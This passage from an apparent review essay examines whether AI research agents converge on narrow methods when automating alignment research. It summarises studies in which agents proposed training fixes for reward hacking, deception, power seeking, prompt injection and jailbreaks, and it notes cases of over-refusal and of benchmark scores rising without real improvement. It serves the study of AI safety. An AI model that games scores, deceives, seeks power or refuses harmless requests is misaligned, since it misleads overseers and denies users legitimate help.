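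Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found no structural component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the lack of originality may be due as much to working for 40 hours on one graphics processor as to the use of AI. Hiding the scoring method roughly halved the efficiency of the two models they tested this way, though with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Since the researchers set every problem, the results don't show whether models can pick good ones.

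*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more of that choice. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the results. The proposing models' first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than chance, but there was no evidence that they did better than picking the experiment each model had written first.

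Weak rankings are a good reason to run every listed experiment when experiments take few resources, but doing so can't test an idea that nobody listed. Only about 5% of the experiments in Kanke's study opened a new direction, and 44% matched follow-ups that models had already listed as obvious. For one paper, the four larger models, each working once alone and once as a team, wrote the same experiment first all eight times.

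Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from cheap experiments. He argues that as research gets cheaper to carry out, senior people with good taste become more valuable, because somebody must turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which matter. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, where running many experiments helped a lot, but only after people had chosen the problem and found a way to score it.

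### Variety within one framing

Clark describes proposing research directions as the only meaningful role that a human played in the study, which understates the contribution of the people who chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. But he is right that the extra variety came from people, and supplying it took little effort, since a researcher could write nine such directions in a few minutes.

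All the hints were about how to raise PGR. One agent could look inside the student while another reweighted its training data, but both would still be treating the supervision of smarter systems as a problem of recovering accuracy from bad labels. Nobody asked an agent whether accuracy on questions with known answers is a good stand-in for supervising a system that might have goals of its own. The hints preserved method diversity, but neither team had any paradigm diversity.

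A tenth hint could have sent an agent to the tiling problem, but the scoring server would have had no result to measure. The experiment shows that a sentence can get an agent to switch techniques, but it didn't test whether a sentence can get an agent to do useful work under a different framing. Wen and colleagues hope that giving agents well-specified problems will free people to do vaguer and riskier work, which would leave the choice of framing to human researchers.

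## What 1,601 machine-proposed safety methods had in common

Anthropic's April experiment covered a single problem, with one team of agents of each kind. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the much larger study mentioned above, reports 1,601 proposals by AI agents for training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models. The paper has also appeared under a slightly different title. For most behaviours, nearly all the proposals used the same basic training method. The agents worked under the same limits on every problem, which helps to separate the influence of the research literature from that of the task.

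### How the agents worked

Each run dealt with one alignment failure, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) or prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). Four agents first surveyed the literature. Chen and colleagues had them write up each method as a short recipe, with the settings needed to reproduce it, so that later agents would build on existing work.

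Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper on its top choice, citing at least five earlier works. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small open model. A separate program scored the result. The agent posted its score and code to a forum the whole team could read, then started again in a fresh session, keeping a file of notes on what it had tried.

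The score combined three to five public benchmarks (standard tests) for each failure. If $s_b$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $b$, $s_{b,0}$ is the untrained model's score and a perfect score is 1, then

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_{b,0}}{1 - s_{b,0}}, \qquad \text{overall score} = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{k} c_b\right)^{1/k}$$

Here $c_b$ is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes on benchmark $b$, and $k$ is the number of benchmarks. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 40%. One that closes 60% on two of them and nothing on the third has the same ordinary average but scores zero.

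The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top leaderboard method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The methods behind these gains may have weakened other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but they report that their check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. They also report that instruction-following got worse on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

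### One training method for each failure

Suppose a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia but switches to Sydney when a user objects. There are several standard ways to train this out of it:

- Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the objection followed by a good reply, and trains it to produce that reply.
- Preference optimisation uses two replies, one that sticks with Canberra and one that gives in, and makes the correct reply more likely relative to the other.
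- Self-distillation takes the answer that a frozen copy of the model gives when nobody objects, and trains the model to answer the same way when somebody does.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write many replies, scores them, and makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Of the 1,601 proposals, 901 (56%) mainly used supervised fine-tuning, 448 (28%) used preference optimisation and 220 (14%) used self-distillation. Another 30 merged the weights of several models, and only two used reinforcement learning.

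| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the best method | Most common training method | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 96% | Preference optimisation | 100% |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Self-distillation | 98% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% |
| Power seeking | 41% | Preference optimisation | 95% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% |
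| Deception | 82% | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% |
| Social bias | 60% | Preference optimisation | 61% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | 67% | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% |

The totals make the agents look more varied than they were on any one problem. Over all 1,601 proposals, the entropy of the five training methods is about 1.5 bits, equivalent to 2.8 equally popular methods. For sycophancy alone, assuming the remaining 2% of proposals all used one other method, the entropy is about 0.14 bits, equivalent to 1.1 methods. Most of the variety in the totals comes from the agents favouring different methods for different failures.

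Chen and colleagues call each failure "a method monoculture" and attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. For sycophancy, the agents followed a 2023 paper that used synthetic data to reduce the problem. For power seeking, most applied direct preference optimisation, a widely used technique also published in 2023. For jailbreaks, they combined ordinary safety training with a 2024 method that edits the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing.

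On two failures, concealing uncertainty and jailbreaks, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better. The shares for those failures look fairly even because the agents mostly used one method and then the other, so there was less variety at any given moment than the totals suggest.

The switch is still good evidence that agents can change methods easily. But preference optimisation was one of the general techniques the survey was meant to cover, and the second most popular method in the whole study. The agents moved between well-known methods, which doesn't show that they would move to an obscure one.

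These categories are broad, and the agents invented a lot within them. Their best method for deception, which counts as supervised fine-tuning, used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement added by the user was true or false. The model had to confirm the true statement and correct the false one. Always contradicting the user would not work, so the model had to judge whether the statement was true. On sycophancy, many agents altered the frozen copy's internal activity to make it agree with the user less readily, then used it as the teacher.

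Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how complex each method was. For every failure, methods became more complex over the run as agents added parts to existing ones. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones didn't reliably score higher.

### What came from the literature and what came from the task

The agents favoured self-distillation for sycophancy and preference optimisation for power seeking. The compute limit can't explain this difference, because it was the same for every failure. Differences in the literature on each failure are a natural explanation, but the benchmarks and the models being trained also differed, and a method might have dominated because it suited them.

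The timing suggests that the literature shaped the agents' choices. For most failures, one training method dominated from beginning to end, including early in the run, when the agents had few scores to learn from. They must have preferred that method before the results came in. The preference could have come from the survey or from what Claude learned in training, both of which consist largely of published research.

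Following the literature may simply have been a good idea. In separate runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted which methods the agents could use. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the best result closed 4.5% of the gap when agents could construct their own data, and 6.0% when they had to use public data unchanged. Allowing self-distillation and free choice of data raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions on method raised it to 26.4%. On sycophancy, then, the agents' favourite was much better than the most common method in the study as a whole, so agreement on one method is not enough to show lock-in. But each condition had only one run, and none forced the agents to try something the literature neglects.

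The rarity of reinforcement learning shows the influence of the task more clearly. It is among the best-known ways to train language models to behave well, so agents that copied the literature should have proposed it often. The agents proposed it twice in 1,601 attempts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit of about 30 minutes on one processor, which is plausible because reinforcement learning needs many rounds of writing and scoring replies. *PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, allows ten hours on one processor, about twenty times as long.

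Model size may also matter. Wen and colleagues found in April that directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on small models, which they attributed to the models' limited abilities. The models in the main August experiments had only two to seven billion parameters. Running the same agents with more time, and then with larger models, would show which limit matters more. If either limit kept reinforcement learning out of the search, the cause was the budget people set, not the literature.

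Several other patterns follow from the rules. Agents could not use a stronger model to write training examples, so 74% of methods used the target model's own outputs. They had to preserve general abilities, so 63% of methods included something to hold the model close to its original behaviour. Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a one-line hint for improving on each benchmark. For hallucination, one hint was to answer using only what the passage states. Such hints very likely affected what the agents tried.

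The choice of score also had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not trained for, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 out of 100, but its model refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed a check for such refusals scored 21.6. Without the check, the agents would have built on models that refused more harmless requests.

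Removing the survey was the most direct test of the literature's role, but it gave only weak evidence. On sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap with a survey and 20.7% without one. Agents with both the survey and internet access closed 23.3%, which suggests how noisy these numbers are. Each figure comes from one run, and Chen and colleagues say that results vary more between repeated runs of the same setup than between setups. They compared the runs by score, so the test doesn't show whether agents without a survey tried a wider range of methods. Those agents had also been trained on much of the literature, which no experiment can undo.

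Shared weights, data and training are another possible cause, which the study can't separate from the others. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that they may make AI agents' work more alike than the work of different people. Another company's model might have mostly proposed other kinds of methods, even if given the same papers.

The human ideas in the study offer a rough comparison, since people draw on the same literature as the agents but don't share their weights. People and agents had the same information and constraints, and for deception at least, the best idea from each had the same core, which was to train the model towards the honest answers it already gives when nobody is pressing it.

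The human ideas were somewhat less predictable, though. Three Claude models rated how surprising each idea would be to a researcher who knew the field, from 1 to 100. Across seven failures, human ideas averaged 42 and a random sample of the agents' ideas averaged 33. The agents' winning methods averaged 36. Scores from 21 to 40 were for obvious combinations of standard techniques, and scores from 41 to 60 were for sensible but less obvious adaptations. The judges may have found other Claude models' ideas more obvious than a person would.

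### Starting from human ideas

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The contest favored the agents. The researchers submitted each idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas a team of agents typically had about 150 scored attempts. The scoring rule added to the humans' disadvantage, because an otherwise good idea got zero if one benchmark didn't improve. At least one human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero on only four of the seven failures. Some comparisons in Anthropic's summary are even more uneven. On deception, it compares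 the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, with the average of six human ideas, which was 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, and they suggest that agents could find promising methods for humans to refine.

The more useful test for lock-in used the human ideas as starting points. In 30 new runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human idea per run and told them to build it faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it if another approach clearly did better after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

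All 60 runs used a survey of human research, so the results don't show that agents can do without human ideas. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they didn't test whether human ideas help. They found that one more idea, from someone who knew the same field, didn't improve on what the agents would have chosen from that literature.

In a further test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared the variety of proposals from three kinds of team, running each kind seven times. The first kind had no human idea, the second shared a single idea among its five agents, and the third gave each agent a different idea. They sorted the proposals into eight method families and measured entropy over a moving window of eleven proposals.

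Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 equally popular families, compared with 1.5 bits for teams with a shared idea. The difference was gone after about 20 proposals. By the second half of the run, both kinds of team and the teams with no human ideas were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families. The teams with no human ideas had the highest average final score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

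Chen and colleagues started the agents in different places and let them choose freely where to go next. They repeated the test seven times, and on average the agents soon settled into one family of methods. This is the study's strongest evidence for the inheritance argument.

The shared forum probably made the methods more similar, since agents could copy whatever was scoring well. But it may also have improved their scores. In a single sycophancy run without the forum, the score after 150 methods was 17.1%, compared with 23.3% with the forum. A lab that wanted more variety might therefore have to give up some of this benefit, at least for part of a run.

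### A judge that rejected familiar ideas

Chen and colleagues also tried blocking familiar ideas throughout a run. In new runs on sycophancy and power seeking, a model with web access rated each proposal for surprise, on the same scale as before. Agents could train only proposals that scored above 60, but could submit as many as they liked.

The winning method's rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas for those failures scored 36 and 41. Part of the increase was automatic, because the judge had already excluded every method rated 60 or below, but the agents still did well under that requirement. The best benchmark score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking.

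The independent audits were less consistent. They used Petri, in which one AI model invents conversations intended to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the replies. The unusual power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one in conversations of every length tested. The unusual sycophancy method was worse than the ordinary one and only slightly better than no training at all, despite its higher benchmark score. Perhaps it raised benchmark scores in a new way without making the model much less sycophantic. There was only one run on each failure, so luck could also explain some of this.

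This result is the study's strongest support for the argument that automated exploration takes little effort. The agents usually proposed familiar methods, but a simple rule got them to propose unusual ones without lowering the benchmark score, and each rejection used up only one iteration. However, the judge rated the novelty of a training procedure, so a completely different account of what sycophancy is, or why it matters, would not have counted.

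### Whether variety improved the score

Chen and colleagues state that how broadly agents explore "does not correlate with hill-climbing performance", citing the ten main runs, in which the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. In an appendix, they interpret the same runs rather differently, describing the exploratory first quarter of a run, when scores reached about 80% of their final value, as the productive part.

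Neither interpretation is well supported. The comparison uses the best score so far, which can never fall, so it would rise alongside any declining measure of variety, even if the two were unrelated.

Large early gains don't show that variety helps either, because almost any search produces them. Suppose the agents learned nothing and every proposal got a random score between zero and one. The expected best score after $n$ proposals would be

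$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 0.976 after 40 proposals and 0.994 after 160. The search would reach 98% of its final value in the first quarter, although the proposals at the end were just as varied as those at the beginning. In the real runs, variety in the first quarter was also only a little higher than later on.

The measure of variety also has problems. For each failure, Chen and colleagues sorted proposals into seven to ten method families that a model had drawn from the literature, so an idea unlike anything published would have had no family of its own. The choice of categories can also reverse the result. All the proposals on reward hacking used preference optimisation and were uniform in that respect, but when sorted by method family, reward hacking was one of three failures on which the agents kept exploring to the end. That finding means little for reward hacking, because Chen and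 colleagues measured variety over a moving window of 41 proposals and the run had only 44, so every window covered nearly the whole run.

A better test would compare teams working on the same failure, some of which stayed varied while others didn't. The jailbreak experiment came closest, but its extra variety lasted for only about 20 proposals and didn't improve the result. The experiment therefore can't show what would have happened if the agents had stayed apart.

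This is probably why the study doesn't contradict the April one, in which starting directions helped a lot. Those directions kept the agents spread out, while the August ideas didn't. The April directions were also vague. The August agents received complete methods to build first, which were more like the ready-made ideas that had worked badly in the April development runs.

The problems may also have differed in how much variety could help. If a team's favourite method is already close to the best available within the time limit, having some agents try other methods won't achieve much. In April there seems to have been more to gain from leaving the default. The August study also used a newer Claude model and gave it a literature survey, so the model may have needed less help choosing a direction.

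Or the April result may have been partly luck. The August finding deserves more confidence because its comparisons rest on 30 runs against 30 and on seven runs of each type of team. But the finding is only that giving agents a detailed idea from an expert and then letting them wander doesn't help. It has little bearing on short hints that keep agents working on different things.

### A search made only of training fixes

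Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures that already had public benchmarks. This made sense for finding out whether agents can fix such problems, but it also gave the agents an established literature to follow on every problem. The study therefore cannot show whether agents would converge less on a subject with few papers or would apply the nearest familiar method to it.

Every proposal also had to be a program that trained the target model and returned the result. An agent could use almost any intervention, but it could not submit a better definition of deception or an argument that a benchmark measured the wrong thing. In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues restricted the options further in this test, letting Sonnet 5 create training data but not propose new training methods, to limit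 the cost and time of each attempt. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

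## Research ideas from language models and from published papers

The agents in the August study were trying to raise a score and had about half an hour of computing time per attempt. Either constraint could have narrowed their search. But language models also propose a narrow range of ideas when people ask for one with no score to raise or experiment to run. Some of the narrowing therefore seems to come from the models themselves, although the wording of a request can also affect what they propose.

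### One reading list, two ideas

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined what ideas language models would propose from the same starting points as 11,683 published papers. About half the papers came from three machine-learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, a natural-science journal. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, then read the titles and abstracts of those works and each proposed one new idea.

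GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave every idea one of seven labels for the gap it addressed, such as a missing explanation or a risk of failure, and one of seven for its method, such as measurement or formal derivation.

Suppose the earlier works are six papers on sycophancy. One proposal might start from the claim that the usual tests can't distinguish politeness from real agreement, and offer a test that can. The gap it addresses is a lack of evidence, and its method is measurement. Another might start from the claim that the people who measure sycophancy and the people who train it away have ignored each other, and offer a framework that joins their work. The gap it addresses is a missing connection between lines of work, and its method is synthesis.

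The models made the second sort of proposal far more often than people did.

| | Published papers | Range over the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap is a missing connection between separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalised entropy of gaps | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalised entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Chen, Zhao and Cohan normalised the entropies by dividing them by $\log_2 7$, the maximum for seven labels. The published papers' gaps were as varied as if they were spread evenly over 6.1 labels, and the models' gaps as if they were spread evenly over 2.9 to 4.4. For methods, the equivalent numbers are 6.0 for the papers and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models.

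The difference was larger in machine learning, the subject closest to most alignment research. Missing connections motivated 14.0% of the human ideas in that field and 58.7% to 82.3% of the models' ideas. In *Nature Communications*, they motivated 10.2% of the human ideas and 24.3% to 54.2% of the models' ideas.

### Narrower than people, but also different

Two sources could have the same entropy while favouring completely different gaps. Chen, Zhao and Cohan therefore also calculated the *total variation distance*, which is the smallest share of one source's ideas that would have to change label to match the other source's mix. If $p_c$ is the share of human ideas with label $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of a model's ideas with that label, then

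$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each misplaced idea twice, once as a surplus under one label and once as a shortfall under another.

For example, 52.2% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas were based on missing connections, 40.1 percentage points more than in the published papers. This surplus accounts for practically all of the model's total distance of 0.400 from the human mix of gaps. Apart from rounding, none of the other six gaps was more common in the model's ideas than in the papers. The nine models' distances ranged from 0.348 to 0.521 for gaps and from 0.211 to 0.391 for methods.

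The nine models neither copied the published mix, which would have given a distance close to zero, nor exaggerated it, which would have produced mostly whatever was already most common. If all seven labels were equally common, each would have a share of 14.3%, so connecting separate work was a slightly less common motive than average in the published papers. Synthesis was a rare method in those papers. The models usually combined existing work, though only a minority of the published papers did.

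This complicates the inheritance argument. A model may well learn its subjects and techniques from the literature, but it doesn't necessarily use them in the same proportions. Agents that chose their own projects might therefore shift a field towards a style that few of its human researchers had chosen, though that shift wouldn't obviously be helpful.

A model's tendency to connect ideas could even benefit a neglected paradigm. If half the papers on its reading list were about agent foundations and half about interpretability, a proposal to combine the two might be quite valuable. But somebody would have to put the agent foundations papers on the list.

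The models did seem to neglect theory. The study's closest category to theoretical alignment research is formal derivation, which covers proofs, definitions and mathematical models. It accounted for 1.4% of the ideas from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 1.9% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even if all of DeepSeek's formal ideas came from the machine-learning half, they would make up only 3.8% of that half. In human machine-learning papers, synthesis had a 6.6% share, and the published entropy (0.968) is so high that every other method must have had at least about 7%. Formal methods were therefore at least 1.8 times as common in those papers as in DeepSeek's machine-learning ideas, and probably more.

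### What the models did with extra time and information

Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that two models produced less varied ideas with reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. The share of Qwen3-8B's ideas based on missing connections rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and the share using synthesis rose from 38.7% to 52.2%. The equivalent number of equally common gaps fell from 3.6 to 2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed smaller increases, from 52.2% to 59.1% for missing connections and from 22.5% to 30.7% for synthesis. Perhaps a model that goes through several ideas before answering is more likely to give the safest one.

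More information about the earlier works didn't help either. On a subset of 1,000 papers, the same two models read the full text of the earlier works and wrote their own summaries to replace the abstracts. Ideas based on missing connections rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek. In each of the three model families with two sizes in the main comparison, the larger model was further from the human mix of gaps than the smaller one.

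Bad writing or vague thinking doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-5.4-mini also rated how precisely each idea identified a problem and how generic it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the published papers on both, yet about 35% of them would have had to address a different kind of gap for the mix to match the human one. Someone who read only one of its proposals would have no reason to suspect that the next few would be similar.

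To see what the ideas had in common, Chen, Zhao and Cohan had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each human idea and each idea from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to one sentence without the technical details, then compared the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. "Replace" was more common in the human ideas (9.13%, compared with 0.92% of the models'), as was "decouple" (2.33%, compared with 0.21%).

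The models usually took a popular technical concept and combined it with something closely related. One such concept was multi-omics integration, which combines several kinds of biological data, such as data on genes and proteins. The models supplied two-thirds of the ideas but accounted for 95% of this concept's appearances. The human authors more often changed one specific part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one.

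This difference probably matters for paradigm diversity. A proposal that combines two methods usually keeps the assumptions behind both, but a new framing of alignment has to replace an assumption, such as the idea that safety is a property of a model's answers and can be scored one answer at a time. If models rarely propose replacing even a component of a method, they may be unlikely to propose a new way of stating the field's problem.

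Despite the talk of integration, the models' ideas drew less evenly on the reading list than the human ideas did. Chen, Zhao and Cohan measured how similar each idea was to each of the earlier works, and the similarities varied less for the human ideas. But a model had selected those works because they seemed to have shaped the human paper, which gives the human idea an advantage on this measure.

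### Whether published papers are a fair comparison

Before a paper is published, its authors drop their weaker ideas, run experiments, rewrite the motivation to suit the results and pass peer review. The models' ideas went through none of this. Reviewers often dislike papers that merely combine two existing methods, so people may think of many such ideas and publish few. A better comparison would give researchers the same six abstracts and ask for an idea by the end of the day. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain, and this seems to be the study's most serious weakness.

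The instructions may also have encouraged synthesis. The main prompt described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and said that the motivation should "synthesize the research gap". Chen, Zhao and Cohan repeated the test on two models, using more neutral verbs in the prompt. The share of ideas based on missing connections fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of verb wasn't the main cause for these two models. But both prompts supplied several papers and asked for one coherent idea based only on them, which is close to asking the model to combine them. The human authors could also draw on failed experiments, conversations and everything else they had read.

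The labels are another source of doubt, because one of the nine models under test assigned them. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them. Their agreement was 0.84 for gaps and 0.81 for methods, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, they could see the model's label when they judged whether it was acceptable, and people tend to accept a reasonable label they are shown.

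Each model also gave only one idea per reading list, in response to a simple prompt. A researcher would normally ask for more ideas, reject the obvious ones and push the model towards different ones. More elaborate systems try to automate this.

Even a perfect version of the study would provide little direct evidence about paradigms in alignment, because a theorem about how training generalises and a theorem about self-modifying agents would both count as formal derivation. The study best supports the claim that models have strong default habits in how they construct ideas, at least with this kind of prompt. The fivefold difference in synthesis is much less certain, because nobody has measured what people's unfiltered ideas look like.

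### Twelve models with similar hypotheses

Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the same reading list were more similar to each other than either model's were to the human idea. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result from a separate test of more models. Using several models may therefore do less to offset their default habits than it would if each model had different ones.

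Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 on biology. Each model responded to each paper ten times, each time proposing a new hypothesis that extended it. The researchers then used another model to turn each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close the lists were using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in exactly the same direction.

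For the materials papers, two hypotheses about the same paper had an average similarity of 0.72 when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers averaged only 0.39, so the higher figures weren't just a result of all the hypotheses being scientific prose. The biology papers were similar, with averages of 0.76 for the same model, 0.69 across companies and 0.30 across papers.

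Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct hypotheses each set of ten effectively contained, using a measure that counts near-duplicates as partly the same item.

| Source of the ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one added less than one distinct hypothesis. Changing the paper added far more, which suggests that the variety of a model's ideas depends more on what it is given to read than on which company built it.

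The lack of a human baseline is a serious omission. The prompt required a hypothesis based on a gap or open question identified in the paper. Authors often list such questions at the end, so ten human readers might also have produced about three ideas between them. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes partly from the later stage of training that rewards answers people like, but their test can't confirm this because they didn't compare models before and after that stage. If they are right, the narrowing comes partly from the preferences of people who rate chatbot answers, as well as from the scientific literature.

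Studies outside science do have human baselines. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. The model's ideas were seven times as likely as the human ones to rank in the top 10% by customers' willingness to buy, but were more similar to one another. Terwiesch and colleagues also found lower diversity among model ideas in the earlier studies they reanalysed. Newer models' ideas were more diverse than older models', though still less diverse than people's, so the problem may be shrinking. However, product ideas are very different from research proposals.

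Repetition is easy to miss when judges see ideas one at a time, as they did in much of the early work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto's 2024 study, which involved more than 100 language-technology researchers, as an example. The amount of repetition also depends heavily on the request. In the pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one research direction for each of 24 researchers. The suggestions fell into 22 distinct groups, so there was very little duplication, presumably because each was for a different person.

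### Which papers the models favour

A model's citations also show its preferences. An agent that builds mainly on highly cited papers will probably stick to a field's main topics, and agent foundations has few highly cited papers.

In an early test, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to suggest references for machine-learning papers from memory (*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*). The suggestions resembled human citations but favoured highly cited papers more strongly.

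Later work found the same tendency, though some of the figures exaggerate it. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the median paper cited by each of ten models had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. But people also tend to cite papers with more citations than most, so the field median is the wrong comparison.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Citing Less Critically*. They removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements with the same number of references. The models generally chose papers 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones people had chosen for the same purpose. The difference was much smaller for citations critical of earlier work, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did. But the models criticized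 earlier work less often, in 10.7% to 17.2% of their citations, compared with 19% of the human ones.

The models were less insular than people in one respect. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases that Liu and colleagues could trace, while the models cited the author's circle in only 0.5–1.6%. This fits the argument that an agent has no personal loyalties to overcome. It also means that models may overlook unpublished or obscure work that human authors hear about through friends. In a field of eight or ten people, that work could be much of the literature.

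Models agree on which papers to cite even when they aren't shown how famous the papers are, so fame can't be the whole explanation for their preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, changed the dates and hid the citation counts. Eleven models each wrote 120 short articles. For each article, a model was given 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

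The most popular tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies largely preferred the same papers. Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices were indistinguishable from random ones. However, one person completed 41 of the 53 human responses, which weakens the comparison.

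Alemohammad and colleagues don't know where the shared preference comes from. GPT-5 mini's favourites stayed nearly the same after other models reworded all the titles and abstracts, so it wasn't relying on familiar phrases. It may have learned which ideas the field values, which would be a fairly direct form of inheritance. Or the models may have come to similar views of what makes a paper worth citing, which might simply be good judgement.

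The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied ones, so their preference doesn't seem to disadvantage theory. However, only 11 of the 120 papers were theoretical, and all of them concerned an ordinary machine-learning technique. In trial runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. An agent with enough computing time to follow up most of its reading list might therefore give unpopular papers a fair chance, but one that could follow up only a few would probably pick the same papers as every other agent.

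## Attempts to make research agents leave the mainstream

Research agents left to themselves tend to return to popular ideas. Several groups have tried to prevent this, mostly outside alignment. Some got a wider range of ideas, and one also got clearly better results. In two other studies, agents varied their methods a good deal without encouragement, so the narrowing probably depends partly on the task.

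### A loop that kept adjusting the same settings

In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simple kind of automated research, in which a language model edits the program that trains another model, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit if a score improves. They repeated this process for hundreds of rounds on four tasks, including training a small language model from scratch and teaching one to solve school mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits in most runs.

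The agent kept changing different lines of code in different ways, so its edits still looked varied, but the ideas behind them narrowed. When the agent was training a small model from scratch, 74% of the edits it kept by round 200 adjusted the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) or related settings. A typical one lengthened a warm-up period from 200 steps to 220. On another task, He and colleagues sorted the edits into nine kinds. The entropy of the mix fell from about 2.5 bits at round 30 to 1.7 at round 300, which is equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common kinds to 3.3.

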